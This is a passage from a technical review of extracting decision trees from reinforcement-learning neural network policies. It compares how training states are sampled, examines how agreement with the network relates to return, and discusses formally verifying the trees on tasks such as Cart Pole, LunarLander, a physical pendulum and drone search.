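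With oblique trees, rollouts and bounding-box sampling have similar sums, but rollouts matched ITER on Acrobot and failed on LunarLander, while bounding-box sampling did the reverse. More than half of ITER's lead over bounding-box sampling comes from Acrobot.

Using a threshold also means that a tree that misses by a single point counts the same as one that crashes every time. On the continuous version of MountainCar, bounding-box trees passed at depth 1 but fell below the threshold at depths 2 and 3, so the 1 in the table is not very reliable.

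### Better data needs a more expressive tree

Replacing CART with oblique trees, and rollouts with ITER as the source of training data, lowers the sum from 38 to 18. Either change alone helps little. The sum is 37 for oblique trees with rollouts and 35 for CART trees with ITER.

One likely reason is that an oblique test has a weight for every feature, and the training states have to vary enough to determine all of them. On Cart Pole, a single oblique test was enough with ITER or bounding-box sampling, while rollouts needed depth 3. ITER's rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold close to zero:

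$$4.904x-0.183v+19.150\theta+1.520\omega\le-0.0003.$$

The position's weight is about 26% of the angle's. It is about 7% in the one-test rule from the first section, which came from recorded episodes and had to last only 200 steps. A good policy keeps the cart near the centre, so its recordings contain little information about how strongly to react when the cart is far from the centre, and a rule that reacts too weakly may let the cart drift. The two rules copy different policies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

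The researchers also changed the weights of ITER's rule one at a time. Setting the velocity's weight to zero made no difference to the return. Lowering the angle's weight reduced the return, and so did moving the threshold away from zero in either direction.

CART has the opposite problem. ITER's data can reveal where a slanted boundary runs, but CART can only approximate it with a staircase of axis-parallel splits. On LunarLander, ITER's CART trees failed even though a tree of depth 10 has room for 1,023 such splits, while three oblique tests were enough to solve the task.

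Pendulum is an exception. ITER's data reduced the depth CART needed from more than 10 to 7, so better data can help an axis-parallel tree too. The study did not test CART with bounding-box sampling, so it is unclear whether the bounding-box results also depend on oblique tests.

### Equal samples, unequal effort

All three methods had the same number of labelled pairs, but ITER tried far more trees. At each depth, the other two methods fitted ten oblique trees and kept the best, whereas ITER fitted ten in each of eleven rounds and kept the best of all 110. A complete run over the ten depths took correspondingly longer:

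| Task | Rollouts | Bounding box | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 125 s | 478 s | 1,189 s |
| Cart Pole | 187 s | 203 s | 2,040 s |
| MountainCar | 85 s | 105 s | 850 s |

Bounding-box sampling was slow on Acrobot because an episode there ends when the agent succeeds, and its trees kept failing.

The extra attempts may account for part of ITER's advantage, since oblique trees fitted to the same data vary a lot. Suppose each tree has a 2% chance of solving a task. The best of ten then solves it 18% of the time, and the best of 110 solves it 89% of the time, even if the later rounds add nothing useful to the data. A fair control would have been to fit 110 trees to the rollouts and keep the best, but the study does not include this.

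Luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. CART produces nearly the same tree each time, so it gains little from repeated attempts, and its improvement on Pendulum probably comes from the new states. Plots of the training data for that task show that ITER's trees visit regions the network's episodes don't reach. The return rose most in the first few rounds, when those regions were new to the data, and hardly improved after the tenth round.

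### Trees that score higher than the network

On every task except CartPole-SwingUp, some ITER tree at least matched the return of the network it copied. The oblique trees did so at depth 1 on Acrobot, 3 on LunarLander and 6 on Pendulum. On Cart Pole, the network had the maximum return of 500, so a tree could at best equal it.

The researchers think the trees improve on the network because they are too simple to copy its odd behaviour. Their results for the continuous version of MountainCar fit this explanation. ITER's trees do best at depth 1, with a return of 94.2 against the network's 93.5, and as they get deeper, their return falls towards the network's. The researchers report that shallow trees also do slightly better than the network on the discrete version, but their plot shows −104.1 for the depth-1 tree and −101.2 for the network. ITER's oblique trees overtook the network there only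 at depth 4.

Many of these margins are small, and ITER selects the tree with the highest measured return, so some of the apparent gains may be due to chance.

### A real pendulum

In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues tried ITER on a physical version of CartPole-SwingUp. An aluminium rod almost a metre long hangs from a motorised cart, and ten times a second the policy moves the cart left, moves it right or leaves it alone. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Each step earns up to 1 point for keeping the rod high and the cart centred, plus 10 points if the rod is nearly still and within five degrees of upright, so the return mostly measures how long the rod stays balanced.

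By the earlier estimate, balancing takes up about 85% of a full recording. Trees trained on full recordings failed to swing the rod up. After extensive preliminary tests, the researchers kept only the first 350 steps of each episode, which lowers the share of balancing to about 57%. This is a crude form of reweighting, and it works because the rare states all come at the start.

Even so, trees trained only on these recordings rarely got the rod upright. The researchers then ran ITER for ten rounds, training ten oblique trees of depth 10 in each. The returns varied a lot within a round but began to rise after round 4. The best tree came from round 7 and had an average return of 7,595 over five episodes, compared with the network's average of 7,139 over 100 episodes. By then, states visited by the trees made up 28% of the training data.

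The tree's lead of 456 points does not show that it was better than the network. Its returns over five episodes had a standard deviation of 827. If ten equally good trees were each scored on five such episodes, the best score would on average be about 570 points above the trees' true average return, which is more than the tree's lead. Engelhardt and colleagues claim only that the tree and the network perform comparably.

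After round 7 the returns fell again. The researchers suggest overfitting, but the cause could also be chance or the instability of trees retrained on a growing dataset. ITER keeps its best tree, so a late decline alone does no harm. But there was only one experiment, and in another the returns might have peaked in a different round or not at all.

Time was the main constraint. Ten rounds of ten trees, with five episodes per tree, make 500 episodes. With a 90-second pause after each episode for the rod to come to rest, the 500 episodes take up to 26 hours. Running 100 episodes per tree, as in the simulations, would have taken about three weeks.

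The final tree was also very hard to read. Even after the researchers merged branches that led to the same action, it had 497 tests, each on a weighted sum of four features. The tree had about 36% fewer parameters than the network, which is itself small.

### Training in one pass or with DAgger

Garrido-Merchán compared one-pass training on recordings of the network with DAgger on three of the same tasks. The students were ordered lists of if-then rules whose conditions compare single features with thresholds, as in an axis-parallel tree. The thresholds divide each feature's visited values into 2 to 12 groups, and more groups let a list divide the state space more finely.

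The returns below are averages over the middle half of the trained networks. There were 15 networks for Cart Pole and Acrobot and five for LunarLander.

| Task | Network | DAgger, 2 groups | DAgger, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 221 | −201 | 155 |
| Cart Pole | 490 | about 210 | 480 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −87 | −85 |

On LunarLander, one-pass training failed at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240. Its lists crashed the lander even when finer thresholds made them agree more often with the network on held-out recordings. Lists trained with DAgger had positive returns with six or more groups. On Cart Pole, DAgger did better than one-pass training at every setting. On Acrobot, the two methods performed almost equally.

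These results agree well with the seven-task comparison, even though the networks and the kind of student were different. Recordings were again enough for Acrobot but not for LunarLander. DAgger's best LunarLander lists, with about 300 rules, also stayed below the official threshold of 200, as ITER's CART trees had. Single-feature tests seem to suit this task poorly even when the data is good.

But training on recordings can work on LunarLander. Dhebar and colleagues' trees with curved boundaries landed the craft in 93% of episodes after one pass over recordings with balanced actions. More flexible tests and balanced actions can apparently make up for some of the states missing from the recordings.

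### The lists against CART and VIPER trees

Garrido-Merchán also trained CART and VIPER trees with the same DAgger loop on Cart Pole and Acrobot. On both tasks, the rule lists scored lower than the trees for all 15 networks. They were 78.5 points below the CART trees and 76.2 below the VIPER trees on Cart Pole, and 15.0 and 14.0 points below on Acrobot. The Acrobot gaps are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero, so the lists did not match the trees there as Garrido-Merchán claims.

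These margins are averages over all the threshold settings. With 12 groups, the Cart Pole lists were within about 20 points of the maximum return, so most of their average deficit must come from coarser settings. Choosing the lists' thresholds by Gini impurity, as is done for trees, did not close the gap on average.

The VIPER trees differ from the CART trees only in the weighting, which made no visible difference. The two were within about two points of each other on Cart Pole and one on Acrobot. This does not contradict VIPER's large advantage on Pong, because the weights here came from the network's confidence in its actions rather than from Q-values, and Cart Pole leaves little room for improvement once DAgger has supplied the states. None of the studies in this section compares ITER with a VIPER that uses Q-values.

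In another of Garrido-Merchán's tests, the choice of features mattered much more than the weighting. An agent on a small grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The students learned from networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid and then acted on grids of other sizes.

| Student | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, relative features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relative features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
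| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

Relative features describe where things are from the agent's point of view, and trees that used them typically had 14 to 17 leaves. Trees that used row and column numbers had more than 350 leaves and were useless on a grid of a new size, where the same numbers describe a different situation.

The key-and-door task mentioned earlier has only 16,944 reachable states, so he labelled them all. No states were missing from the data, so the quality of the labels mattered more. With fully trained networks, six-rule lists reached the best possible return of 0.812 every time. With networks whose training he had cut short, the typical return was 0.603, and ten of the 15 lists did worse than the network they copied. Labelling every state did not prevent this, because the labels record only the network's most probable action,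 which was often a poor choice. The networks themselves pick actions at random, using the probabilities they assign.

### ORCAID's nine tasks

*ORCAID* compares different models while keeping the sampling fixed, using a DAgger loop with the same clustering and noise settings for each. Its own models are oblique trees that the program simplifies into rules, with a linear formula for the action in each region. The comparison also includes CART trees, which have a fixed action in each leaf, and Cubist, a rule learner that combines single-feature conditions with linear formulas. The actions are continuous, and each figure is an average over nine runs. A score of 100 means the model did as well as the network.

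| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 95 | 93 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 | 82 | 85 |
| Swimmer | 90 | 101 | 95 |
| Reacher | 80 | 81 | 56 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 | 85 | 47 |
| LunarLander | 90 | 88 | 39 |
| Hopper | 89 | 86 | 17 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103 | 69 | 5 |

CART keeps up on the first four tasks, though with much larger trees, and falls far behind on the other five. The linear formulas, which CART lacks, seem to matter more than oblique tests, because Cubist has no oblique tests and stays close to ORCAID on every task except the double pendulum. On the double pendulum, small errors in the force quickly make the poles fall, and a tree with one fixed force per leaf constantly makes such errors. CART's score there stayed at about 5 from depth 4 to depth 20, so neither more leaves nor the DAgger loop helped.

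On the single inverted pendulum, Cubist limited to one rule, which is a single linear formula with no tests, scored 101. It did as well as the network and better than any of the trees in the comparison.

The amount of noise that can be added around visited states also differs between tasks. The standard deviation was 0.15 on five of the nine tasks, 0.05 on Reacher and the double pendulum, 0.02 on Hopper and 0.01 on Half Cheetah.

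When noise is added to every feature, samples lie further from their cluster centres the more features there are. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the distance is typically about 0.21 for two features and 0.62 for 17, as in Half Cheetah. The smaller standard deviation reduces the Half Cheetah distance to 0.04. ORCAID also used 6,000 clusters on Half Cheetah, compared with four on Mountain Car, so its Half Cheetah samples were close to ordinary recordings.

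Every model used the same sampling, so the table cannot show how much clustering, noise or the DAgger loop contributed. *ORCAID* includes an ablation study that isolates the effect of each component, and it cites the results as support for combining them.

### Which tasks favour which method

Recordings of the network are enough when the agent can easily recover from mistakes. Trees trained on them solved Acrobot and MountainCar at depth 3 or less. In both tasks, a wrong push usually causes only a short delay, and the agent can build up speed again from wherever it ends up. The episode also ends at the goal, so the tree never has to hold a delicate position.

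Training on states the tree itself visits matters most when the tree has to reach a delicate position from far away and then hold it. Pendulum, CartPole-SwingUp and the real pendulum all require this, and a soft landing is similar. The network's recordings contain too many balanced states and too few failed attempts to reach balance. An unstable equilibrium alone is less of a problem. Cart Pole has one, but its episodes start with the pole almost upright, and a depth-3 tree trained on recordings solved it.

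How well bounding-box sampling works depends on how the network acts outside the states it usually visits. It did as well as ITER on Cart Pole and LunarLander, where the network probably follows the same simple pattern throughout the box. On MountainCar, the network's odd actions in unvisited corners of the box made the shallow trees worse.

These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and results from seven tasks with one network each could fit several other explanations. The later experiments support the first two, since Acrobot again needed only recordings, while LunarLander and the real pendulum needed the student's own states. Nobody has tested the explanation for bounding-box sampling this way. One could test it by training several networks on MountainCar, mapping their actions in the unvisited corners, and checking whether the networks with simpler maps produce better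 shallow trees.

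## What agreement with the network shows

Suppose a tree copies a network that balances the pole. The tree might choose the same action as the network in 98% of states from the network's own episodes, 80% of states from the tree's episodes, and 60% of states drawn evenly from a box around the visited ones. These numbers are invented, but one tree could easily have all three scores, because a fidelity score holds only for the distribution of states used to measure it.

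With 98% agreement, someone who watches the network control the pole and uses the tree to predict its next push will be right 49 times out of 50. This does not show that the tree can balance the pole itself. For an error rate of 2% and 500 steps, the $eT^2$ bound allows a loss of 5,000 steps, ten times the length of an episode.

The 80% is the tree's agreement with the network on the states the tree reaches when it is in control. It is lower than 98% because of distribution shift. One wrong push in five may make the tree fail or do no harm, depending on the states in which the wrong pushes occur, so one has to run the tree and measure its return to find out.

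The tree's 60% agreement with the network is hardly better than a coin toss, which would agree half the time, so the tree is a poor guide to the network over the box as a whole. The figure also depends on how wide the box is, and some of the states in the box may be impossible. With four features, the visited states may fill less than 1% of the box, so the 60% is almost no evidence of how well the tree matches the network in normal operation.

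Researchers often test a tree on a random part of the data they collected for training. If half of that data comes from the network's episodes and half from the tree's, the invented tree scores 89%. The same tree can score anywhere from 80% to 98%, depending on the mixture.

An agreement score should also be compared with a baseline, such as a rule that always chooses the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid by switching connections. The network can choose among 219 actions, and a tree with 100 leaves agreed with its most probable action in 78.3% of the test states. But a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states resemble the training states, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement, and a rule that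 always takes that leaf's action would agree in at least 67.9% of the test states. The researchers also kept only states in which some power line carried more than 85% of its limit, so the score does not cover a more lightly loaded grid.

### Three uses for a tree

A tree meant to replace the network as a readable controller needs a high return over new episodes. Its training states should include those the tree itself visits, with more weight on states where a mistake would lower the return most, if the Q-values are good enough to identify them. Agreement with the network matters only if it helps the tree achieve a high return, and even frequent disagreement is harmless in states where the choice of action doesn't affect the return.

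A tree meant to explain what the network does in normal use needs to agree with it on the states the network itself visits, in the proportions in which they occur. Recordings of the network are the right training data for this, and the test set should consist of whole episodes not used for training. The tree never has to control anything, so the training data should leave out states that only the tree would reach, since a small tree may use some of its splits on them.

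*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree as a stand-in for the agent it explains, and trains the tree with DAgger on states from both the agent and the tree to stop errors from accumulating. Errors accumulate only when the tree acts for several steps in a row, so the tree's states are unnecessary for explaining single actions. They help if someone follows the tree through a whole episode to work out where the agent would end up.

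A high average can hide a failure in rare situations. If the network brakes in 1% of states and the tree never brakes, they can still agree in the other 99%. Anyone who uses the tree as an explanation should therefore also check agreement for each action.

The remaining use is to find out what the network would do in unusual states, for example after a gust of wind or with a faulty sensor. This requires sampling only those states, either evenly over the range that could occur or by disturbing recorded states. For a single state, one can simply run the network. A tree can summarise the network's outputs for thousands of states, unless the network's behaviour is too irregular for a small tree to capture, as it may be in the unvisited corners of the MountainCar map. Low fidelity would then show that the network's behaviour is irregular, provided that larger trees match it better.

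One way of sampling can sometimes serve several purposes. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) used 1,000 randomly generated decision problems to compare sampling states from the teacher's runs, from the student's runs, and uniformly. Learning from the student's runs gave closer agreement with the teacher on both the student's states and uniformly chosen ones. The student also matched the teacher's return in about a third as many steps as with the teacher's runs, and about a tenth as many as with uniform states. But those students were not small trees. A student that can represent the teacher exactly can improve its agreement in some states without losing it in others, whereas the one-split tree in the first section could get only one of two boundaries right.

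### Trees that earn more than their network

A tree can have a higher return than the network it copies, as several ITER trees did. The formula behind VIPER's weights expresses the difference in return as the sum of what the tree's actions gain or lose compared with the network's, so an action on which the two agree adds nothing. The tree can therefore get a higher return only by disagreeing with the network in states where the network's action was not the best one. If the higher return is not due to luck, the tree is an imperfect description of the network.

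A tree that corrects one of the network's bad decisions in a critical state could earn a higher return while fidelity stays at 99.9%. Someone checking the network would probably most want to know about that decision, but the tree does not contain it.

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* suggests that such trees are too simple to copy the network's mistakes. This is plausible, but the paper's most striking illustration does not support it. The odd areas on the MountainCar network's map lie where its episodes never go, so mistakes there cannot lower its return. The tree's small advantage must come from states that do occur, perhaps because it places a boundary slightly better. The paper also treats return as a measure of fidelity in the regions that matter for the task. By that measure, a tree that beats its network looks perfectly faithful, although it must be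 acting differently.

Two policies can also earn equal returns while behaving differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole with a continuously varying force. Both the network and a tree of depth 7 kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in every test episode. But the network pushes smoothly, while the tree keeps switching the direction of the force. This difference would matter a great deal with a real motor, but it doesn't affect the return because the reward counts only the steps survived.

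Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ten networks. These are some of their average returns:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Half Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They suggest, only as a possibility, that the first LunarLander network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. That network scored well short of the 200 points needed to solve the task, so the tree had plenty of room to improve on it. On the continuous version, where the network performed well, the tree did slightly worse. On the two simulated robots, Half Cheetah and Walker2d, the trees lost about half of the return. A tree omits the parts of the network's behaviour that are too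 complicated for it to represent, which can include skilled behaviour as well as errors.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. If the return falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing half the batch. For continuous LunarLander, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the return fell from 237 to 206. The decline was uneven, with a return of only 138 at 116 leaves. On Acrobot, some pruned trees did better than the original, which they again attribute to overfitting.

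This kind of pruning suits a tree that will replace the network, but it is risky for a tree meant to explain it. The method removes a branch if doing so hardly changes the average return, without checking whether the tree still agrees with the network. It can therefore remove a rarely used branch that contains the network's response to a rare event.

The power-grid tree also earned 23% more reward than its network. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds then shuffled the values of one feature at a time to see which features each policy depended on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who read the tree to learn what the network reacts to would probably get the wrong answer, although shuffling can mislead when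 features are related, as loads and connections are.

They give several possible reasons for the tree's success. The network was only partly trained, the data concentrated on stressed states, and the network picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The last reason is not specific to trees, since a network can also be made to always take its most probable action. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is a different policy, which may earn more or less than the random one. A fair comparison would include it, and this one does not.

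Another result in the same study shows how loosely agreement and return are connected. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, agreed with the network in only 63.3% of the test states, 15 percentage points less than the single tree. Yet its return was almost the same, at 5,581 compared with the single tree's 5,584.

### What a proof about the tree covers

Tests on samples always leave some states untried, but formal verification can cover every state in a region, one leaf at a time. If equations for the environment are also available, a solver can work out what happens to all of those states at once.

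Bastani and colleagues used this to check a tree that plays a simplified Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the tree moves a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball from falling out. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. To cover games of any length, they set out to prove that a ball that starts in the upper half is always back there within 40 steps. If so, the same argument applies from the new position, and the tree never loses.

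The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and the paddle's action is fixed within each leaf, so the claim that no start leads to a loss can be written as a long combination of linear inequalities. The researchers gave Z3 the opposite claim, that some start does lead to a loss. Z3 is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect games, but Z3 found a losing start. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers found two repairs. One was an extra test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. (Lengthening the paddle changes the game and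 leaves the tree as it was, so that proof holds only for the longer paddle.)

Bastani and colleagues report that the counterexample did not occur with the original network, so the flaw was only in the tree, but they add that they cannot know whether the network has other flaws. The proof for the repaired tree does not establish that the network never loses.

A proof also applies only to a model of the environment, and often only to a fixed number of steps. For a version of the pole task, the same researchers proved a tree safe for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) looked further ahead in *VESPA*. They divided the starting states among the leaves, computed a box containing every state the tree could reach next, and repeated this for each step. A verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" may be a false alarm because the boxes are slightly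 too large.

The researchers applied this method to three VIPER trees with almost perfect returns. All three were safe for ten steps, but the method could not prove any of them safe for 200. The researchers found actual episodes in which two of the trees failed. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

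One can also verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes tools that take a trained network and a safety property and look for a counterexample or a guarantee. Verifying a network is usually much slower than verifying a tree. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state can change before the policy's action changes. The measurement took under three seconds per state for a tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and on a fifth the tool had no answer after an hour.

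Farooq and Iqbal tried to apply results about their trees to the networks. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out pairs. In the main experiment, five drones look for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The researchers turned the trees into a model for a probabilistic model checker and tested it against 18 requirements. The model met 16 of them, including all five on safety. Its probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two requirements it missed were that the drones capture all the targets in at least half of the episodes and that they divide up their roles often enough.

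The model is itself an approximation. It adds randomness to each leaf's action and represents the drones two at a time, replacing the others with statistics from separate runs. Its probabilities are calculated for drones that start at random positions, so they do not cover drones that start close together.

For the step from trees to networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound. If the two disagree in a share ε of steps, the chance of any disagreement in *T* steps is at most *T*ε, which gives

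$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+T\varepsilon = 0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2 .$$

The bound on the collision probability is at least 1 here, so it is useless, as the paper acknowledges. It would guarantee a collision probability below 1% only if the tree and the network disagreed in at most one of about 29,000 steps.

They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the model's 0.3%, and captured all the targets in 48.2%, compared with 43.8% in the model. The collision rates may have been closer because only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks happened within two cells of another drone. These runs are good evidence about the networks, but they are simulations that don't require the trees. If the trees fly the drones instead, the model's results don't have to hold for the networks, although the model's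 other approximations remain.

### What to report about an extracted tree

A report on an extracted tree should state where the training states came from, including any weighting, noise or filtering. It should give the agreement with the network together with the distribution of the test states, and the returns of both tree and network over new episodes. It should also give the tree's size and type, and the number of trees the researchers tried before choosing this one. For the invented tree, such a report could be quite short:

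An axis-parallel tree of depth 4 with 11 tests was trained on 30,000 unweighted states from 60 episodes of the network. It agrees with the network in 98% of the states from 20 other network episodes, 80% of the states from 20 of the tree's own episodes, and 60% of 10,000 states drawn evenly from the box around the visited states. Over 100 new episodes, the tree balanced the pole for 410 steps on average, and the network balanced it for 500. The tree had the highest return of ten trees in a separate set of episodes.

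Someone could use this tree to predict the network's next push in normal use. If they needed a controller, the 410 steps would be a reason to fit another tree with data from this tree's own runs.
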